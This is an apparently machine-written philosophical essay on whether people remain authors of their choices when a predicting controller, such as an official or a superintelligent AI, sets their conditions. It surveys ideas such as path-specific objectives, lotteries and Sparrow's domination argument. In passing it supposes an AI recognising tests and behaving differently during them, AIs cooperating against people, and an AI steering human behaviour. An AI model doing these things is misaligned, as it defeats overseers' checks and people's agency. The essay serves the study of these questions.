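| 1 | Neuroscientists stimulate his brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly |
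| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly |
| 3 | His family and community trained him as a child to reason selfishly |
| 4 | He grew up normally in a deterministic world and reasons selfishly |

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, he then argues that like cases should be treated alike. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. If determinism is true, everyone is in the same position as Plum in the fourth case.

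In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg), knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will deliberate carefully and bring the event about. After that she never interferes. The argument is that Ernie is not free and does not differ in any relevant way from a person who developed from an ordinary zygote in the same universe, so nobody in a deterministic universe is free.

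These stories are about determinism, but their first step bears directly on controllers. If Plum and Ernie aren't responsible, perhaps Anna isn't either. However, the official does much less to Anna than the controllers in most of these stories do. The neuroscientists who stimulate Plum's brain come close to controlling him directly. The ones who program him at the start of his life decide what his response function will be, as Diana does for Ernie, which means setting a whole column of the table. The official takes Anna's response function as it is and only chooses a condition, which is one row in her column.

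Plum's upbringing is the closest of these cases to indirect control, since training a child means setting conditions for many years. An official who decided how Anna grew up would be far more like Diana than an official who built a cycle lane when Anna was 40. The same goes for an AI that managed everyone's environment from birth, because it would help to decide what people wanted and then give it to them.

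Some compatibilists accept that the manipulated person is responsible, which is known as the hard line. They can argue through Pereboom's cases in reverse. If Plum can be responsible in the fourth case, as compatibilists think, and no case differs from the next in a way that matters, then he can also be responsible in the first. Many people find this hard to believe of someone whose brain is under constant outside control. A hard-liner can answer that the neuroscientists are guilty too, and that their guilt is striking enough to distract us from Plum's. The hard line fits Anna's case better than Plum's, because nobody is interfering with how she thinks.

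Other compatibilists take the soft line. They hold that manipulated people are not responsible but that people in an ordinary deterministic world differ from them, so they have to explain the difference. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, considers four ways of understanding Mele's argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism. A general problem for such arguments is that they need the controller to matter at one step but not at another. If Ernie is unfree because Diana planned his life, then people whose lives nobody planned differ from him. If he is unfree only because his universe is deterministic, then Diana is irrelevant, and the story gives compatibilists no new reason to change their minds.

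This may show that ordinary people can be free in a deterministic world, but it doesn't show that people who live under a controller can be. If Ernie is unfree because Diana planned his life, then people whose lives an AI has planned may be unfree for the same reason.

### How closely the act follows the controller's aim

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take the soft line and explain what makes a manipulator different. Every act has many causes, and some are connected to it more reliably than others. They suggest that the source of an act is the cause whose connection to it would hold under the widest range of changes in circumstances. In ordinary life, this is usually something about the person, such as what they want and how they reason. Ernie's parents also helped cause what he does, but they were not aiming at that act, and a small change in circumstances would have broken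 the connection.

If Diana had wanted Ernie to do something else, she would have made a different zygote. If the world around him had been different, she would have adjusted the design to get the same act. Ernie's act therefore follows her aim more reliably than it follows anything about him, which makes her its source.

We can apply this to the official by imagining ten versions of Anna with different tastes. If the town builds a lane with no particular aim and six of the ten would use it, whether Anna cycles depends on her tastes. If the official can predict each version exactly and has a suitable condition for each, all ten will cycle or all ten will drive, whichever the official wants. The outcome then depends entirely on the official's aim. If the official could find a suitable condition for only seven of the ten, the outcome would depend partly on the official's aim and partly on Anna's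 tastes.

On this account, authorship depends on prediction and reach, and a controller becomes more of a source of an action as it gets better at both. The programs that steered people to click one of two squares about 70 per cent of the time would be partial sources of those clicks.

However, this makes authorship depend on things that never happen. Suppose Anna sees the new lane, likes it and starts cycling. If the official would have given up had she ignored the lane, the act seems mostly hers. If the official had a subsidy ready in case the lane failed, and a free bicycle in case the subsidy failed, the act seems mostly the official's. But in both cases Anna uses the same lane for the same reasons, and the official never offers her anything else.

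In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which a man called Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. If Frankfurt was right, an unused plan to intervene doesn't make an act any less the person's own.

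Reserve plans can still take away a kind of freedom. The philosopher Bruce Langtry imagines a prison whose governor can predict, five minutes ahead, when a prisoner will form the intention to leave. She normally keeps the doors unlocked, but whenever she makes such a prediction, they lock before the prisoner can get out. No prisoner is free to leave, but one who is happy there and never thinks of leaving stays by his own choice.

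An official with backup plans can therefore take away Anna's freedom to avoid cycling and still leave the decision to cycle to her. Unlike Black, though, the official helped bring about the result by building the lane she responded to.

### Two ways to give away a million dollars

Yudkowsky's example in *Free to Optimize* shows how much of an outcome depends on a person's effort. Let e be the amount you earn by your own work. One AI foresees e exactly and tops it up to a million dollars:

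final sum = e + (1,000,000 − e) = 1,000,000

The other AI gives you a million dollars whatever you earn:

final sum = 1,000,000 + e

Your earnings cancel out of the first formula but not the second.

| You earn | Top-up AI gives | Final sum with top-up AI | Final sum with flat-million AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
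| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

*Counterfactual dependence* means that the outcome would have been different if you had chosen differently. Under the flat-million AI, the final sum depends on your work in this way. Under the top-up AI it doesn't, unless you would earn more than a million by yourself, in which case the AI gives nothing and every dollar you earn above a million adds to the sum. In the bottom row, the flat million is 4,000 times larger than the $250 top-up, yet it leaves more of the result to you. The size of a controller's intervention is therefore a poor guide to how much the controller decides.

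The two voices in the essay agree about what actually happens. They disagree about what would have happened if you had done no work. The first voice assumes that the AI has already handed over $250 and left. On that assumption, the formula is

final sum = e + 250

so every dollar you earn counts, and doing nothing would leave you with $250. The second voice keeps to the top-up formula, because the AI would have foreseen your idleness. Both formulas give $1,000,000 when e is $999,750, and they differ for every smaller amount.

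The second voice defends its answer with Newcomb's Problem. A reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some people take both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Others take only the closed box, because people who do that end up rich. They reason that the prediction would have been different if their decision had been different, and the second voice reasons the same way about the AI's gift.

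If the AI predicts exactly, nobody receives $250 and then does no work, so the second voice is right about how the final sums of people who work and people who don't would compare. The first voice is right that your work produced $999,750, since no one else earned it. One can reasonably say that the work was yours and that the AI decided the total would be a million.

The first voice then imagines another AI, which gives you a million dollars because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750 and foresees that you will earn $999,750. The gift and your final sum are the same as with the flat-million AI, but the second voice agrees that this AI has constrained your life more. The first voice finds this alarming because it means judging a helpful AI by the details of its reasoning as well as by its actions and their results.

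The second voice replies that sometimes we care only about results. If you were trying to cure cancer, you wouldn't mind whether you or the AI found the cure. But you might want to earn your own money, and then it matters how the result comes about. Yudkowsky adds that people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. If so, an AI can't solve the problem by hiding its arrangements so well that people feel in control.

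A reader commenting on the essay suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, which doesn't require knowing how the AI reasons. Another comment proposed checking whether a change in what you did would change the final result by the same amount. An extra dollar of earnings adds a dollar to the final result under the flat-million AI and nothing under the AI that aims for exactly $1,999,750, so the test distinguishes them even though they give the same gift.

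The test also allows for cases in between. Suppose an AI makes up only half of the gap between your earnings and a million dollars:

final sum = e + 0.5 × (1,000,000 − e) = 500,000 + 0.5e

Each extra dollar you earn now adds 50 cents, so part of the result depends on your work.

An official who can predict exactly and set enough conditions treats Anna as the top-up AI does. The less she likes cycling, the more the official spends on lanes and subsidies, so she cycles whatever her tastes are. If the official had built the lane and accepted whatever followed, her tastes would have affected whether she cycled.

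### Decisions that someone else foresees

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, thinks that a decision remains yours even if a superintelligence has foreseen or simulated it. In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, he compares such an AI to the laws of physics. Everything in your body obeys those laws, and you still decide what to do. The same is true when an AI predicts or even carries out your decision, because it isn't predicting you unless it follows what you would decide.

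He also compares a person to a computer program. An optimising compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, often rearranging it so much that the original is hard to recognise. The meaning of the original code still determines what the machine does, even if someone has deleted that code. In the same way, an AI might work out Anna's decision by a quite different and much faster process than the one in her brain, but the answer would still depend on what she would decide.

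Nesov makes an exception for people who have been overwritten or strongly manipulated. He would say that they are no longer there to make a decision, even under pressure, and that something else is acting in their place.

Several people objected that the AI doesn't have to make Anna's decision if it can choose what she responds to. One commenter compared this to boiling water. Someone who puts a kettle on a stove doesn't control how heat moves inside it, but they still boiled the water. In the same way, an AI that can predict a person, work backwards from the result it wants and set the right inputs has determined the result. Another commenter accepted that the immediate cause of such actions would be within the person, but thought the ultimate cause would be elsewhere if the AI never failed.

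The kettle is a good comparison for control over results but a poor one for authorship. Water can't act for reasons, so only the cook could be the author of the boiling. Anna has reasons for cycling and acts on them, so the act could also be hers.

Nesov tried to answer the objection in a later essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. He accepts that different influences would lead the same person down very different paths, so he considers all the life stories a person could have, under every possible influence. Each story depends partly on the influences in it, but the whole collection depends only on the person. He then sets aside the stories in which something rewrites the person's brain, and looks for some that contain no superintelligent AI or expert swindler. He uses what the person would do across the remaining stories to judge which decisions are legitimately theirs.

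Nesov's collection closely resembles the response function. It belongs to the person just as Anna's whole column belongs to her, and the controller only selects which part of it becomes real. The proposal doesn't specify which influences are acceptable. Nesov would mostly let the people in the stories settle this through their own decisions, but someone has to choose which stories to start with.

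His idea suggests a way to judge how much the official's selection contributed. Suppose there are 1,000 conditions under which Anna could decide without anyone deceiving her or tampering with her brain. If she would cycle under 900 of them, a condition chosen at random would probably have had the same result, so the official's selection contributed little. If she would cycle under only one, and the official searched for it and found it, the search explains far more of why she cycles. Her decision is a genuine response in both cases. The count depends on how we list the conditions, so it can give only a rough comparison.

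A controller's selection can be decisive without being objectionable. One commenter on Nesov's first essay imagined an AI that arranges a minor car accident to help someone find a spouse, choosing a moment when two well-suited people are both ready to meet someone. The commenter saw this as a more elaborate version of what a friend does by seating two guests next to each other at dinner. The couple would still fall in love for their own reasons, though they might want to know about the accident.

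### Blaming more than one person

Two people can both be responsible for the same result, so the question of whose choice it was may have more than one answer. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, writing about three centuries ago, compared the God of the Molinists to a mother who knows that her daughter will give up her virginity if a certain man asks her at a certain time and place. The mother arranges the meeting, takes her daughter there and leaves her to do as she likes. Bayle was arguing that middle knowledge doesn't clear God of blame for people's sins. His example works even if the daughter chooses freely, because the mother is to blame for what she did, knowing what would follow.

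English criminal law also treats a free and informed act as the choice of the person who does it, even if someone else foresaw it and made it possible. In 1996 Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the man was an adult who knew what he was taking and chose to inject it. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug. The result is different when the person who acts doesn't know the relevant facts. If someone tricks a nurse into injecting a patient with poison, the law treats the trickster as the killer and the nurse as an innocent instrument. If the nurse knows about the poison and goes along with the plan, both can be guilty of murder.

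## Leaving people a choice when their choices can be predicted

Suppose the official decides to stop steering Anna and let her choose how to travel. The official still has to decide whether to keep the toll and the lane. Keeping them will lead her to cycle, and removing them will lead her to drive. Even if the official does nothing, Anna will do something that the official foresaw and could have prevented.

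This worry came up in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 essay by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. One commenter said that if a superintelligence always foresees your choices and arranges the world to get the ones it wants, you are in some sense serving it, even if it never threatens you. Someone replied that everything a superintelligence does makes some human choices more likely and others less likely, and that since it would know this in advance, it seems unable to avoid coercing people. In a further comment, someone distinguished between deliberately acting on people and acting on the inanimate world while people react. That commenter thought acting on the inanimate world was acceptable, and unavoidable anyway.

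### Affecting people without aiming at their responses

The distinction is sound because knowing about an effect doesn't make it larger. An official who had never heard of Anna would change her journey just as much by building the same lane. The knowledge matters only if the official uses it to decide what to build. We can check this by asking whether the official would have set different conditions if Anna's responses had been different.

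Suppose one official wants Anna to cycle and sets the cheapest condition that will get her to do so. A second official charges a toll to pay for bridge repairs and would charge it however Anna responded.

| | Anna as she is | A fitter Anna | A richer Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no toll | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| With a toll | Takes the bus | Cycles | Drives |
| With a toll and a lane | Cycles | Cycles | Cycles |
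| Steering official sets | Toll and lane | Toll | Toll and lane |
| Result of steering | Cycles | Cycles | Cycles |
| Result of the fixed toll | Takes the bus | Cycles | Drives |

The steering official looks at f before choosing a condition, so we can write that condition as c(f). The outcome is f(c(f)), which is cycling for every version of Anna who would cycle under some available condition. Under the fixed toll, the outcome is f(toll), which differs between versions. Both officials may predict Anna's choices exactly, but only the fixed toll preserves the counterfactual dependence that the top-up AI removed.

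Conditions can also change in response to a prediction without steering anyone. A café that knows what Anna will order can start making it before she arrives. If she wanted tea, it would make tea, so she still gets what she would have chosen. A steering controller changes the conditions so that they cancel out the differences between people. So a judge has to check both whether the conditions change and whether the result stays the same when they do.

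A controller that passes this test can still be to blame for what happens. If the official knows that a low railing will lead a particular cyclist to fall into the river, they cannot excuse leaving it low by saying they would have done the same for any cyclist. A controller that ignores what it knows about people will miss some chances to protect them.

### Skinner and Rogers on inevitable control

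In a 1956 debate with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers in the journal *Science*, Skinner argued that people's surroundings always control what they do, whether or not anyone designs those surroundings. He thought it better to control behaviour deliberately and well, because refusing to do so leaves the control to accident or to other people.

Rogers's *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior* describes psychology as becoming an "if-then" science, which discovers what behaviour will predictably follow if certain conditions exist. One of Rogers's objections was that Skinner left out what choosing is like; he did not object that people are unpredictable. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* quotes Rogers as saying that people have "an inner experience of choice" in addition to the circumstances that control them.

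The feeling of choosing is a poor guide to who is in control. Anna has it when the official steers her, and would have it if nobody did. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, warn that AI could cause more and more of people's actions while they keep a false sense of being the cause.

Rogers had a better argument from his work as a therapist. Therapists set conditions too, for example by listening without judging, and can predict that the client will become more self-directed. In the 1962 conversation recorded in Skinner and Rogers's *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (1976), he describes clients who at first feel controlled and later feel that they are choosing. He also argued that someone has to decide what the control is for, and that they can't use science to make that decision.

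Skinner was right that no surroundings are neutral, but some leave people more choice than others do. The fixed toll affects all three versions of Anna and still lets them travel differently. Rogers's therapist goes further and helps clients make more of their own decisions. The therapist usually doesn't know what those decisions will be, but an exact predictor would. If two therapies made a client equally independent, but one would lead him to leave his wife and the other to stay, the predictor would have to pick one knowing this. It would need some way to keep that knowledge from determining its choice.

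### Stable rules that make no exceptions

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposes giving people a world with better rules and then leaving them alone. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. He takes the idea from law. He once assumed that judges follow precedent out of respect for the past, but later learned that they also follow it because people can't make contracts or plans unless they know how the courts will decide. His other example is gravity. People know it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, but learn how it works and use it for their own purposes.

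Under rules like these, a controller could not adjust the conditions to each person. Without feedback, it would also have much less control over particular events in the distant future.

But an exact predictor could still choose rules for their effects on particular people. A law that gives a free bicycle to anyone over 40 who lives within 90 metres of a bakery sounds general but might apply only to Anna. Keeping the law short makes such targeting harder. A comment on the essay suggests that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, that is about 7.2 million words. If each word is a choice among 1,000, it provides about ten yes-or-no settings, so the whole law provides about 72 million. By the counting limit, this is far too few to settle even one yes-or-no choice for each of eight billion people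 in whatever way the controller likes, but it is more than enough to target Anna or to aim for a total.

Other commenters doubted that good rules could be so simple. One expected that the rules people want would be complicated enough to need something like intelligence to apply them, so people would be governed by an alien mind. One reply was that rules seem simple when we can predict them. Judges reason in complicated ways, but people can anticipate their decisions because they reason in similar ways. People may be less able to anticipate a superintelligence's decisions, because it might not reason as they do.

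An outside judge can check how long the rules are, whether they have changed, and whether any clause applies to suspiciously few people. The judge will find it much harder to learn why the controller preferred these rules to others that looked equally good. One safeguard would be to make the controller commit to the rules before it learns anything about the people who will live under them, but this can't be done if the controller already knows those people.

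### Deciding without forecasts of people

A controller could keep its forecasts of people out of its decisions. In the online discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one participant describes a superintelligence with no "slack". If it would be even slightly better for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, this AI arranges your surroundings so that you do. An AI with more slack could foresee both possibilities and leave the choice to you. Other participants suggest that an AI might limit its own ability to predict people, or treat the human skull as a black box that it must not influence.

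Ignoring how people behave would make the controller worse at helping them. An official who ignored how people travel would build lanes that nobody used and fail to foresee a dangerous crush at a festival. One participant noted that treating people as black boxes could leave an AI with delusions about the world.

Ignoring forecasts might not prevent steering either, because a controller can use feedback instead, as the official did to keep 40 per cent of commuters driving. To avoid steering people, the controller would have to ignore their past responses as well as forecasts of their future ones.

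A judge could test this by giving the controller two files on Anna that differ only in how she would respond to the lane, and seeing whether its decision changes. Researchers test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Checking that the file contains no forecasts would not be enough, because the controller could work them out from her age, address and past journeys. A capable AI might recognise the test and behave differently during it.

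### Giving no credit for effects through people's choices

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change what an AI is trying to achieve instead of what it knows. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. They train the AI so that it gains nothing by influencing the delicate part.

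To do this, they draw a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. An AI has an incentive to control people's preferences if a path of arrows leads from its action, through their preferences, to its reward. The method removes this path from the calculation of the reward:

1. Choose a default action, such as making no change.
2. Estimate how the delicate part of the world would develop after the default action.
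3. Score every other action as if the delicate part had developed in that way, while counting all the action's other effects.

Suppose the official is choosing between two projects. Resurfacing the bridge would be worth $3 million to the people who drive across it now. A cycle lane would be worth $1 million to the people who already cycle, and another $10 million if it led many drivers to switch. Under an ordinary objective, the lane is worth $11 million and the resurfacing $3 million, so the official builds the lane. Under a path-specific objective that treats travel choices as delicate, the official values each project as if everyone will travel as they would have without either one. The lane is then worth only $1 million, so the official resurfaces the bridge.

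This official still has to know how people travel by default. But if we changed how Anna would respond to the lane and left her default behaviour alone, the official would make the same decision. The official uses only one row of Anna's table, which isn't enough information to steer her.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, because its objective gives it no reason to rescue them.

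They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, so a system could get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. The researchers tried three ways of estimating how tastes would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

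Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can prove a system unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove. For instance, if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a service designed only to show interesting articles would radicalise people even with no incentive to do so.

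The method also rules out many good policies, such as schools, health warnings and cycle lanes, which do most of their good by changing what people do. Someone has to decide which choices count as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. Someone also has to pick the default. If the bridge has had a toll for fifty years, "no change" could mean keeping the toll or going back to a free bridge, and the two would give different scores.

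For effects over more than one step, experiments generally can't separate the part that runs through people's choices from the rest, so designers need extra assumptions or a simulation. A controller with exact prediction would have a very good simulation, so in this case better prediction would make it easier to avoid steering people. An outside judge could read the objective, watch the AI in test cases like the ice-cream one, and compare its effect on people's tastes with that of random recommendations.

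### Drawing lots

Armstrong's essay suggests another way of holding back, for a different purpose. He imagines people searching possible future worlds and choosing the one they like best. If they search enough of them, they will find "siren worlds", which look irresistible but conceal terrible suffering, and "marketing worlds", whose only strength is seeming good. Because such worlds score very highly but are rare, Armstrong suggests that people choose at random among all the worlds they would judge acceptable, or take the first acceptable one they find.

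Armstrong wants to prevent choosers from being misled, but a lottery could also prevent a controller from selecting what others do. Suppose the official lists ten safe and affordable travel plans, then draws one at random. If Anna would cycle under six of them, she has a 60 per cent chance of cycling. If she liked cycling more, she might cycle under nine, so her tastes still affect the odds. The official knows what she would do under each plan but hasn't picked the plan for that reason.

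The lottery gives Anna no more say than a fixed plan would, and it sometimes picks a plan the official knows is worse for everyone. The official can also easily rig it by listing only plans under which Anna will cycle.

A judge can check that the official published the list beforehand, drew once and accepted the result. To find out whether the list was fair, the judge would have to know how people would respond to every plan on it and to the plans the official left out. This could require prediction nearly as good as the controller's.

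### Rewarding the options people keep

Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI should protect people's agency, which they describe as the power to control present and future social, political and economic goals. AI can change what people intend, and this may be the easiest way for it to satisfy their intentions. Having AI do what people intend, which many researchers hope will make it safe, may therefore fail to protect agency. In the paper's simulations of people who take advice from an AI, the AI's influence on their values drastically changed their goals even when that influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to treat agency as a goal separate from doing what people want, with a penalty for reducing it. They also suggest fixed limits on how far AI may influence people's values.

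One suggestion is that an AI might already pre-empt someone's agency if it could predict their future choices with, say, more than 30 per cent accuracy. This can't work as a general threshold, since a coin toss correctly predicts a choice between two options half the time. A correct prediction also doesn't reduce anyone's agency until somebody acts on it.

Scoring agency simply by counting people's options would miss cases where the options remain but get worse. Suppose a traffic controller knows which route a driver will choose, and times the lights so that this route is smooth and every other route is full of red lights. Every road remains open, and the driver notices nothing wrong. The controller isn't steering the driver, because it would have favoured whichever route the driver preferred, but it has made the alternatives much worse.

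The score therefore has to reflect how good the options are, and people disagree about that. Replacing a neighbourhood with a motorway takes away the option of walking to the shops and adds the option of driving quickly across town. An exact predictor could also choose a hundred excellent options for Anna so that she would take a particular one. It would score well on options and still have selected the outcome. A controller that rewards options therefore also has to pass the test of changing Anna's responses.

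Judges could check some of this by trying the options themselves, for example by driving the other routes, but they would need to do so unannounced so that the controller couldn't turn the lights green for them. The long-term effects are much harder to check. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to assess people's future agency because people won't be able to. They list the computation needed to do this for everyone as a limitation. Judges might then have to rely on the controller's own account of how much freedom it had left people.

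### Depending on a master's restraint

All of these methods restrain what the controller does without reducing its power. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that choosing not to control people is a form of control. He replies that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But Washington gave up his office, and other people could have resisted if he had tried to take it back, whereas an AI that fades into the background could return whenever it chose.

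In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people in this position would be unfree even if the AI never interfered. He quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow thinks even pets with kind owners are unfree, because they can run and play only as long as their owners let them.

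He bases this on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the other person's interests as that person sees them. Laws need not be arbitrary, because citizens of a well-run democracy can challenge them and ultimately remove the government. Anna can vote against the official who built the lane, or campaign to remove it.

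This objection applies to a controller that has a large reachable set and that nobody can stop, whatever conditions it sets, so no test of its decisions could answer the objection. Sparrow also expects that people who knew they lived at an AI's discretion would have reason to flatter it, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

Sparrow considers several answers. An AI might act only after asking people what they want, like a civil service carrying out a parliament's decisions, but he replies that people could not enforce this on something far more intelligent than they are. Its makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, but he replies that it could still do so if it did want to, which is enough for domination. Freedom would require an AI that could not, by design, act against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build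 one, and points out that making its goals permanent would do the same to any mistakes in them.

Someone could object that if freedom requires that nobody be able to interfere, no society is free. The citizens of any democracy depend on the restraint of its army, and a large enough group of citizens could always overpower the rest. Republicans can answer that soldiers and citizens must persuade each other to act together, and many may refuse. A single superintelligence might not need anyone's help. The objection is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree, but a lone superintelligence would still be close to the worst case.

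If domination comes in degrees, people can reduce it by dividing power. Suppose several AIs of similar ability each manage part of people's surroundings, and courts and voters can replace any one of them with the help of the other AIs. Each AI would then have a reason besides its own good intentions to respect people's interests, as the official does. This is probably the best reply to Sparrow, but it would fail if the AIs cooperated against people, or if one became much more capable than the rest.

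Yudkowsky pictures a beneficial superintelligence that would cease to exist once people no longer needed it. Unlike fading into the background, that would satisfy Sparrow, because an AI that no longer exists has no power over anyone. But it also couldn't stop somebody from building another one.
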